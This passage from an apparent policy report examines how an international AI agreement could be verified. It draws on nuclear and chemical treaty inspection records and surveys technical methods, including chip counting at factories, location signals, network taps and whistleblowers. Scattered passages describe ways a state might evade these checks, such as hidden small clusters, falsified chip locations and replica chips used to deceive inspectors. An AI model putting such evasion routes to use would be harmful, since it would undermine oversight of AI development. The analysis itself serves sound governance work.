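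In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) is equally pessimistic about a narrower proposal, dismissing calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". Such an agreement would cover two technologies that Vaynman and Volpe place in the dead zone.

Their forecast is about military applications, but many proposals would limit the training of powerful models for any purpose. Scher and colleagues' treaty would forbid large unmonitored groups of chips whether an army or a drug company owned them, so inspectors would not have to determine what the chips were for. The American plan of 1946 treated uranium enrichment the same way. This approach makes cheating easier to recognise, but governments would have to give up or share control of valuable civilian activity.

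Integration is harder to avoid. A data centre that trains a frontier model may also serve paying customers and hold the developer's most valuable secrets, so even a visit to count chips could expose sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their study, but say that most of the technologies they excluded would rate as indistinguishable and highly integrated, and that no international agreement limits them. They add that states had little to gain from limiting such components, so the lack of agreements is only weak evidence that a limit on AI chips would fail.

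AI's rating also depends on which stage an agreement covers. Cost is one of the two things that determine integration, and frontier training is expensive, like uranium enrichment. Running a finished model is much cheaper, and open-weight models spread freely, so that stage is more like biology. The small number of frontier developers is therefore partly connected to Vaynman and Volpe's explanation, because high costs both limit the number of developers and make a technology less widespread. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling, training a model of any fixed level of danger will also become more like biology.

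## What inspection records show as treaties gain parties

If advocates of small groups are right, an agreement among a few states should be easier to check as well as to reach. Official records allow a rough test, because three nuclear treaties involved only the United States, the Soviet Union and its successor states, while two inspection systems cover nearly every country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs one of these systems, called safeguards, to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the other, under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

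| Arrangement | Parties | Sites open to inspection | Inspections a year | Inspectors | Annual budget | Who inspects whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1988–2001 | 2, later the US and Soviet successor states | 164 | 107 on average | Each side's own | No joint budget | Each side visits the other |
| START I | 5 | 103 | – | Each side's own | No joint budget | The US and four successor states visit each other |
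| New START | 2 | – | Up to 36 | Each side's own | No joint budget | Each side visits the other |
| IAEA safeguards, 2023 | 190 | 1,367 | 3,136 | About 275 to 350 | €162 million, plus €28 million in extra contributions | The IAEA visits states |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 2026 | 193 | – | 210 at industrial sites | The OPCW's own | €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification | The OPCW visits states |

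The INF totals come from the Acronym Institute, and the START I sites from a briefing by the head of the American On-Site Inspection Agency. The IAEA published the figures for 2023, except for the number of inspectors. An older IAEA brochure gives more than 275, and heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives the higher number, 350. The OPCW (2025) figures come from the budget its members approved that November. The rows count inspections differently, and the IAEA's count includes visits to check the design of a plant.

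### How two parties check each other

Most verification under New START took place without on-site visits. Each side gave the other a database of its missiles, bombers and launchers, and sent a notification when it moved one. Satellites and inspectors helped confirm the data. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* counts 21,727 notifications and 328 inspections in the treaty's first ten years, or about 66 notifications for every inspection.

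New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten of one type and eight of another, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records that both sides used all 18 in 2011. Rose Gottemoeller, then the department's acting arms control chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine and other reporters that when Russia announced an inspection, the Americans would announce one a day or so later. These matching inspections gave each side a simple way to enforce the rules, because a government that turned inspectors away could expect its own inspectors to be turned away.

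Two parties can also start inspections quickly. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the American inspection agency as a 40-person office when the Pentagon set it up. But American teams carried out 108 inspections in the first six weeks, according to a treaty history published by the Federation of American Scientists. An AI agreement might need a similar burst of inspections at the start to establish how many chips each side had and where they were.

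Routine short-notice inspections were only a small part of the inspection work under the INF Treaty. The State Department's International Information Programs gives the quota as 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 for each side. The United States made 851 inspections in all, so at least 666 were of other kinds, such as visits to watch the destruction of missiles.

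Two-party treaties have no neutral body to rule on disputes. The INF Treaty's joint commission met 23 times in 13 years, but it was a forum for negotiation in which neither side could outvote the other.

### Why mutual inspection does not scale

If every party checks every other, a treaty with n parties has n(n − 1)/2 relationships, each of which needs inspections in both directions. With a central inspectorate, each state deals with one body, so there are only n relationships. The table applies New START's limit of 18 inspections a year to both methods.

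| Parties | Pairs | Inspections a year if every party visits every other 18 times | Inspections a year if one body visits each party 18 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 5 | 10 | 360 | 90 |
| 9 | 36 | 1,296 | 162 |
| 190 | 17,955 | 646,380 | 3,420 |

The last figure is close to the 3,136 checks that the IAEA made in 2023. Mutual inspection at the same rate would have required about 200 times as many. Each state in a five-party treaty would also receive 72 foreign inspections a year instead of 18, and four governments could learn its secrets.

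The formula overstates the problem when some parties trust one another. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States and four successor states took an active part in INF inspections. These five parties formed ten pairs, but only the four pairs that included the United States needed inspections. The successor states also divided the visits to American sites among themselves.

Alliances could matter in the same way for AI. If an American ally became the third frontier-capable state, China would have one more country to check, but the two allies might not need to inspect each other. A third state that neither the United States nor China trusted would add two pairs of countries that need to inspect each other.

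### What a standing inspectorate needs

A central body first needs legal authority over its members. The IAEA's founding statute, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), authorizes it to "establish and administer safeguards". By July 2026, the agency was applying safeguards in 192 states, according to Madden (2026, *Viewpoint*).

An international inspectorate also needs common rules for deciding whom to inspect and how often. Two rivals can each decide what worries them about the other, but an inspectorate must justify treating one member differently from another. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how the agency does this for states in which it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. Agency staff list the ways a state could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting its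 own declared stocks or building a secret plant, and estimate how long each would take. Experts from 13 countries, including the United States and Russia, helped define a model secret plant so that the estimates would be consistent.

Routes that would take two years or less, or that involve material close to weapons grade, receive the most frequent and intensive checks. Several levels of managers and a committee review each plan. The method bases inspections mainly on what a state could do, which is easier for members to accept than a ranking of states by how likely they seem to cheat.

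Members must then trust the inspectorate with their information. The UK government, for example, sends the OPCW yearly declarations about its chemical activities and its programme to defend against chemical weapons. Both agencies have confidentiality rules. A state has more reason to demand such rules when its information goes to an organisation with many members than when it goes to one rival that must reveal as much in return.

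The IAEA's Board of Governors and the OPCW's Executive Council, each made up of some member states, decide whether a state has broken the rules. The OPCW council has required a monthly report on Syria since 2013, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), and each report also goes to the UN Security Council.

Members also negotiate over the number of inspections. The OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year before the COVID-19 pandemic but planned 210 for 2026. India (2025) urged it to return to 241 in 2027, and the approved budget provides for that number. The same budget decision calls on 32 members to pay overdue contributions.

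### What drives the cost

The number of parties explains little of the difference in cost between the two large systems, which have almost the same membership. The IAEA's regular safeguards budget in 2023 was about five times what the OPCW set aside for verification in 2026. The IAEA also made about 15 times as many checks.

The end of the Soviet Union is a cleaner test because it increased the number of parties without adding missiles or moving the missile sites. FAS reports that the break-up did not affect INF inspections, apart from adding three points of entry for the teams. American law came to list eight countries where the treaty's inspections took place, including Germany and the Czech Republic, where Soviet missiles had been based (US Code's *On-Site Inspection Activities*).

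Many IAEA members add almost no work for the agency. In June 2025, 99 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. But these arrangements can also provide weak assurance. Thirteen of the 99 still used an older version that suspends the agency's right to carry out checks, and the IAEA says it can no longer reach a conclusion about those states.

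The number of sites matters more than the number of parties. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors covered 133 sites and made 851 inspections, while Soviet inspectors covered 31 sites and made 540. The Americans had more than four times as many sites but made only about 1.6 times as many inspections. Both sides had the same quota of surprise visits, which kept the totals closer, but the Americans made more inspections overall because the Soviets had more missiles to destroy. Inspectors can also visit just a sample of sites, so doubling the number of sites need not double the work.

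Much of the OPCW's verification spending appears to be fixed. It rises from €33.2 million in 2026 to €34.2 million in 2027, while the number of industrial inspections rises by 31. That comes to about €31,000 for each additional inspection, compared with an average of €158,000 in 2026. The comparison is rough because the verification budget also pays for other work and prices change from year to year. An AI inspectorate would probably also spend more on recruiting experts and building secure systems than on adding a few data centres to its inspection list.

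Suspected cheaters can take up a disproportionate share of the effort. To verify the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the IAEA created an office of more than 250 people and took most of them from other work. The whole safeguards department had 848 staff in 2023. Of the seven aims in the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025*, one is specific to Iran and another to North Korea. The OPCW's accounts understate the cost of its mission in Syria, because members intend voluntary contributions to pay for most of it. In those accounts, a special fund for the mission received €438,498 for 2026, about half a percent of the total.

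Five arrangements are too few to separate these causes statistically, and budgets partly reflect what governments are willing to pay. The IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* keeps to zero real growth (increases only for inflation), although the IAEA reports that the number of facilities and the amount of nuclear material under safeguards continue to rise. Treaty design also matters. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, negotiators simplified the treaty's verification to make it cheaper and easier to operate than START I's.

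These records suggest that admitting many states that do no frontier AI development to an AI agreement would add little to the cost of inspection. A computing limit as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose could add far more.

### Why some agreements have intensive monitoring

Agreements with the same number of parties also differ greatly in how closely the parties monitor each other. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) tries to explain why, using a collection of about 225 bilateral and multilateral arms control agreements dating back to 1713. Such agreements are only slightly more common than wars between states. Some provide for extensive inspection, while others rely on governments to report on themselves.

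Vaynman's explanation is uncertainty about whether the other side wants to cooperate, especially when its domestic politics are changing. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest makes a rival's past behaviour a poorer guide to its next moves. Uncertainty is greatest when a state thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival has a strong incentive to cheat. At 10 or 90 percent, the state is fairly sure what kind of rival it faces.

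The effect on monitoring depends on what states believed about each other before. States that expected cooperation may have relied on an informal understanding. If they become less sure of each other, they write it down and add light monitoring, such as information exchanges. Vaynman calls this hedging. States that expected cheating would have signed nothing. If they begin to think cooperation is possible, they may risk an agreement, but only with intensive verification.

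The INF Treaty followed the second path. In September 1987, American officials met President Ronald Reagan in Miami to settle how much verification to demand, and they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really wanted to limit arms. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two governments signed the treaty in December 1987. Vaynman thinks both governments' doubts probably made it possible.

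Vaynman's explanation does not depend on the number of parties. Vaynman lists membership among several other features of an agreement's design and concentrates on how states observe compliance. The detailed cases include the United States and the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Egypt. Each of these is a pair of rivals, so the number of parties cannot account for the differences in monitoring that Vaynman uses them to explain.

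If Vaynman is right, a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could make an AI agreement possible even if the number of frontier developers stayed the same. It would also follow that two governments that expect each other to cheat would want intensive verification from the start, since a lightly monitored agreement suits only governments that already expect cooperation.

### What a larger body adds and loses

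A larger membership can make inspection more credible. In 2023, the IAEA's safeguards staff came from 95 countries. The agency sends samples to a network of 26 laboratories, some of them in the United States, China and Russia, so a finding does not have to depend on a rival's scientists. Members also share the cost. The OPCW's assessed contributions for 2026 average about €415,000 per member, though richer states pay much more than poorer ones.

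Two governments can gain these advantages without adding other parties to their agreement. In June 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said the agency was ready to verify any nuclear agreement between the United States and Iran, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA chief highlights verification role in potential US-Iran nuclear deal* (2026). An American-Chinese AI agreement could likewise have two parties and neutral inspectors, but no existing agency has comparable experience with AI.

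Neutral inspectors do not always satisfy a great power. According to heise online, the George W. Bush administration wiretapped Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, because it thought he was too lenient towards Iran. Governments are also likely to be cautious about sharing secret intelligence with an organisation whose staff come from many countries, since a leak could expose their sources. The IAEA makes heavy use of information that anyone can buy, such as commercial satellite images. It acquired 1,768 of these in 2023 and more than 2,800 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

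Reaching a judgement can also take longer when a treaty has more parties. The IAEA (2025) dates its unresolved questions about possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran to 2019, but its Board of Governors did not find Iran in breach of its obligations until June 2025. The United States called that decision long overdue (*U.S. Statement*, 2025). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation records that Russia blocked inspections under New START in August 2022 and that the United States declared it in violation in January 2023. The United States did not need any other government to agree. By June, according to the US State Department (2023), it was refusing to host Russian inspectors in return.

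Iran's case was harder to judge than Russia's. Russia had openly turned inspectors away, whereas the IAEA had to work out what had happened at sites Iran never declared. The Board's finding also had the backing of governments other than Iran's main adversary, and a further IAEA (2025) resolution that November commended the inspectors as independent and impartial.

Neither a quick American decision nor a slow collective one restored inspectors' full access. The US State Department (2025) still could not certify Russian compliance with New START at the end of 2024, and inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear facilities in June 2025. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but not to those that had been attacked (IAEA, 2025).

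## Technical designs for verifying an AI agreement

An AI inspectorate would need to find out where AI chips are, what large clusters of them are used for, how much computation each training run uses, and how companies deploy the finished models. Researchers have designed methods for all of these tasks, but few are ready to use. The methods also differ in how much harder they become to apply when an agreement covers more states, companies or data centres.

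*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from the IAEA. Owners of large clusters would first declare, in confidence, what chips they had and what they used them for. Inspectors would then check four things: that the declared training and deployment took place, that the models, data and code obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that nobody had an undeclared cluster. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so the system is only about as reliable as that check.

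The framework covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Lowering that threshold would require more precise measurements and extend the framework to smaller clusters and eventually to consumer hardware.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each a set of methods that could in principle carry out all four checks by itself. If several layers were in place, a cheater would have to defeat them all.

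One layer relies on security features built into AI chips. Secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software, which could then sign a record of the code and data that produced each model. Confidential Computing lets two parties feed encrypted data into a program that both have read, without either seeing the other's data. Companies including Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced versions of it. These features would give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip had done, but Baker and colleagues doubt that they are secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had been certified as highly secure. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

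Network taps are separate devices that would copy a sample of the data that chips exchange, so that analysts could compare it with the declared work without relying on the chips themselves. Engineers could attach some versions to existing machines, but capturing all the traffic between chips would require redesigning proprietary hardware. In 2025, no complete method existed for proving from such data that a cluster had run only the declared job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes instead recording traffic where a data centre's clusters connect to the outside world. This should need far fewer devices, but inspectors would still have to interpret the raw evidence, and it would not help them find undeclared computers.

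Another layer uses sensors that measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would use the readings to estimate how much computation a cluster had done, then subtract the declared work. They would also re-run random parts of the declared work on separate, secured computers to check whether the results roughly matched. The estimates would be imprecise, so a small undeclared job could go unnoticed. Greater precision might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

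The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies, all of which rely on people. These layers need little new technology, so governments could use them at short notice. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched group, and any project will have fewer witnesses as AI systems take over engineers' work.

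Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every problem they identify, but they expect that without much more research, a determined government could get around the three technical layers. Most of the technical problems they list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. Grants for one family of monitoring devices totaled $4.1 million in 2024.

### Using access where technology is not ready

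*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* covers verification between the United States and China, and assumes that the likely cheater is a rich and capable government. It judges most technical methods to be years from use, so it places more weight on physical access as a substitute. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to show that no chips are removed.

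The study also suggests how inspectors could rule out large training runs without seeing any code. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Answers to users' questions are small enough to pass through a slow connection, but training across many groups requires the chips to exchange far more data. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors would have to make sure nobody restored fast connections between groups.

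Training spread over several sites is harder to rule out. If clusters of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a prohibited run, inspectors would have to watch medium-sized data centres as well as the largest ones. Deployment is also difficult to verify, because inspectors would need to know about every copy of a model. The study proposes making it extremely hard to remove a model from its data centre and then monitoring that building closely, but this cannot work for open-weight models.

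### Protecting secrets in a shared data centre

Physical access brings back the transparency-security trade-off, especially in a data centre that also serves customers whose work is unrelated to the agreement. Privacy-preserving checks aim to reveal only whether a state is complying, and Coe and Vaynman's model always allows a deal when checks reveal nothing else. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" of computers that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply and secure the computers so that it could trust the results. The inspected side would control what information left the building, and could limit it to little more than a yes or no. A company could then submit its model for testing without giving the inspectors a copy.

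Who or what runs the tests affects how much they reveal. Fixed software can keep almost everything secret, but its designers must anticipate many forms of cheating. Human auditors can follow up on suspicious results, but they remember what they have seen. AI auditors could also investigate, and inspectors could erase the AIs' memory afterwards. In 2025 Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI systems would be reliable enough for this.

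The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing on existing hardware with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. The participants were cooperating, so the pilot did not show whether the hardware would withstand a hostile government.

More states would complicate these arrangements, because every government would want to examine the monitoring devices for hidden functions. A neutral inspectorate might be easier to trust, but Baker and colleagues expect it to take longer to set up and to lack the intelligence services of a major state. Smaller countries could rely partly on the rivalry between the United States and China, since each would have good reason to expose the other's cheating.

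### Counting chips where companies make them

Small numbers help verification most in the supply of new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record new chips regardless of how many countries bought them. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, but inspectors would still have few factories to watch.

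Some of those factories are in China, so inspectors would need Beijing's cooperation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Factory records would not show where older chips had gone. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine several ways for the United States to check where exported chips are. In one, a chip replies to a trusted server at a known location. Signals take time to travel, so a fast enough reply shows that the chip is nearby. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method works only on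 chips that are installed and connected, and a skilled adversary might be able to falsify the location.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office within a day or two. This would spare inspectors the journey, though the offices would need trained staff and secure storage. They reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports, partly because the American agency that enforces export controls is short of money. On-site inspections can also fail. A 2026 American indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China in a scheme that used non-working replicas to deceive inspectors.

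The United States may soon require some of these checks. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers were considering in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether they have been diverted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version that gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement and allows several methods, including periodic audits. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia, a member of the association, told him it could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this publicly.

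Such a law would test the technology on a large scale. But China would have little reason to trust a system run by American companies under American law, so an agreement would need a version both governments could examine.

### Finding undeclared clusters

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as an agreement's limit falls. They judge that satellites can reliably detect a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, which uses around 10 megawatts of electricity and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. The satellite estimate rests on a single public study, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not confidently rule out that a government that tried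 hard could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Sales records can narrow the search for hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to a particular company. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, but a prohibited training run might need far fewer chips.

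### Which methods scale

Each method becomes harder to use for different reasons as an agreement grows. The table gives a rough assessment.

| Method | More states | More firms | More data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting new chips at factories | Little extra work | Little extra work | Depends on chip output, at the same few factories |
| Location signals | Servers in more regions | Little extra work | Little extra work |
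| Security features in chips | More governments must trust each design | Extra work only for new chip designers | Mostly automatic |
| Network taps and sensors | More governments must examine the devices | More kinds of work to interpret | New devices at each site |
| Re-running declared work | More governments must trust the test computers | More models and code to test | More work to sample |
| Satellite searches | More territory to cover | Little extra work | More buildings to examine |
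| Continuous physical access | More legal and security arrangements | More trade secrets to protect | Staff at each site |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | More languages and legal systems | More employees to reach | More technicians to reach |

Factory counts and location signals scale best because a few suppliers or servers can cover many owners, while continuous access scales worst. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that inspectors could begin periodic visits now, but that such visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Keeping inspectors permanently on site would provide it but cost much more. Interviews also take more people as the number of developers rises, although inspectors could interview only a sample of employees.

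### A two-state agreement compared with a ten-state one

A simple calculation, which treats all 20.2 million chips in the count as equally powerful, shows how much work more members might add. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China. There are no comparable figures for the other eight states in this example, so the calculation assigns all the remaining chips to them, which overstates the work they would add.

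It also assumes that an average American or Chinese site holds 20,000 chips, and that one inspector is always present at every site, which takes about five people per site. The last column assumes that sites in the eight additional states hold 5,000 chips each.

| | Two states | Ten states, equal sites | Ten states, smaller sites in the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips to monitor | 16.6 million | 20.2 million | 20.2 million |
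| Sites to monitor | 828 | 1,010 | 1,555 |
| Inspectors on permanent duty | 4,140 | 5,050 | 7,775 |
| Pairs of states | 1 | 45 | 45 |

Under these assumptions, adding eight states would increase the number of chips by at most 22 percent and the number of sites by 22 to 88 percent. Ten states form 45 pairs, so they would probably also need a central inspectorate. Even the two-state agreement would need more than ten times as many inspectors as the IAEA has. Because permanent physical access would require so many inspectors even with few frontier-capable states, negotiators would have good reason to prefer sampling and automatic monitoring whether the agreement covered two states or ten.

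Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But it also notes that a company based in one country may build data centres in another. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need to specify whether it covered their companies' data centres abroad, and inspectors would need the host countries' permission to visit them.

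Growth in computing capacity could soon matter more than the number of member states. Total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, capacity grows by 22 percent in about two months, which is as much as the eight additional states would add. Some of this growth comes from better chips, so the number of chips and sites probably rises more slowly.

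A lower limit would give inspectors even more work. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Many of these do no AI work, but inspectors would have to confirm which ones. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of sixteen chips, which would cover even smaller sites.

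### Research that needs few chips

These methods mostly assume that dangerous progress requires large clusters. But an agreement that restricted only chips would gradually weaken as algorithms improved. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore lists 28 methods governments could use to check that nobody was doing prohibited research.

Small experiments would be very hard to detect. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett that found developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Researchers who want to advance the frontier therefore need more chips to test their ideas, and larger clusters are easier to find.

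Inspectors could review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might still invent a better algorithm, but it would risk discovery if it used the algorithm on one of those clusters. Automated tools could do much of the review and report only possible violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets and limit the extra staff needed as the number of companies grew. Inspectors would still need assurance that companies had submitted all their code and that nobody could fool the tools.

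Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising ways to detect undeclared projects. Probably only tens of thousands of people could advance frontier research, so it would be feasible to contact many of them. Rewards might also encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests placing full-time auditors inside high-risk organisations, as the United States has done at its nuclear power plants since 1978. Placing these auditors, like placing the evaluators Amodei proposes, is easier when there are few developers.

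AI systems that can do AI research would make secret projects much harder to detect. Most research projects still need both experts and chips, but an automated one would need mainly chips and a copy of a capable model. It would have few employees whom inspectors could interview or who might become whistleblowers. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions, especially if AI systems can do this research before governments sign an agreement. A state with a modest hidden cluster could then keep improving its algorithms even if inspectors were watching every major developer.

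## How many developers are at the frontier, and how far apart they are

The number of developers that inspectors would have to watch depends on where the frontier begins. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens in China. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which users can reach only through a developer's own services. Both counts are matters of judgement, whereas an agreement would need a rule for deciding which developers are at the frontier.

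### Counting developers by capability

One possible rule would cover every developer whose best model scores within a set distance of the leading model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many tests into one score called the Progress Index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on 3 December 2026 with 368 points. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points, and the best American one was Amazon's Ergo, with 323.

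A limit of 30 points would exclude both Moonshot and Amazon, leaving three developers if Gul's three American champions are all near the top. A limit of 35 would add Moonshot, bringing the count to four. A limit of 50 would also add Amazon, bringing the count to at least five, since other Chinese developers may score between Moonshot and Amazon.

The count also changes whenever the leader improves. A new release from Anthropic could push Moonshot outside the limit, and so outside the agreement, although Moonshot's model would be as capable as before.

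### Counting developers by computing power

An agreement could instead cover every developer that has used more than a certain amount of training compute. Developers seldom publish how much they used for their newest models, so the best public evidence is the size of their data centres.

Huawei's data center campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimated that its chips have the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They measured cooling equipment in satellite images to work out how much power each building could use, and looked for water vapour and moving fans to see which buildings were running. They inferred which chips were inside from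 Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They thought only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The table shows roughly how long each site would need for training runs of three sizes. It uses Horinger's rated speed from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and assumes that the whole site works on a single run at 30 percent of that speed.

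| Training compute | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 days | 2 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 months | 17 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | More than 6 years | 6 months |

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore cover any company with a site like Horinger, while one of 10²⁸ would cover only companies with access to the largest sites, unless others combined several data centres. All three thresholds would miss DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A fixed threshold also covers more developers every year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that training computation for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer using one seventeenth as much computation as the leader would reach the leader's present level in two years.

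The companies that own the hardware are not always the ones that develop the models. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all built sites that held the record, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of SpaceX's first Colossus site. So a rule for owners would cover different companies from a rule for developers.

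China also looks much further behind when measured by hardware than by its best models, which trail by months. The record capacity in August 2024 was 80,000 H100-equivalents, and China's Horinger site reached about the same capacity in August 2026.

### Counting states

States are easier to count because two of them have most of the world's AI computing power, although their shares depend on what is included.

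| Measure | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| AI computing power sold since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| All data centres, by power capacity, end of 2026 | 50% | 22% | 28% |

The first row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and the second from Epoch AI's sales estimates. The third row's figures, from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), include data centres that do no AI work. If a state needed a fifth of the world's AI computing power to count as frontier-capable, only the United States would qualify. At a tenth, China would qualify too, though only just by the second measure.

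No third country is close on these figures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes Britain, Germany and Japan, all established supercomputing powers, as having marginal shares. According to Everlyn and colleagues, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have about 14 gigawatts of data centre capacity, compared with more than 24 in China.

Judged by expertise, Britain may be the nearest candidate to become another frontier state, since Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns DeepMind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a public consortium in Switzerland has trained a national model on public supercomputers. This shows that a small country can build its own model, though matching the leaders is much harder. Malaysia has advanced chips but no frontier developer. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese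 AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company ran Nvidia chips there for China's Alibaba. Countries like Malaysia matter to an agreement as hosts for other countries' developers.

### Measuring the capability gap

The capability gap is the difference between the best American and the best Chinese models, but most published figures compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. The two comparisons usually give similar results, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American.

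| What is measured | Model or models behind | Latest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Time since a closed model first reached the same score | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days, December 2026 |
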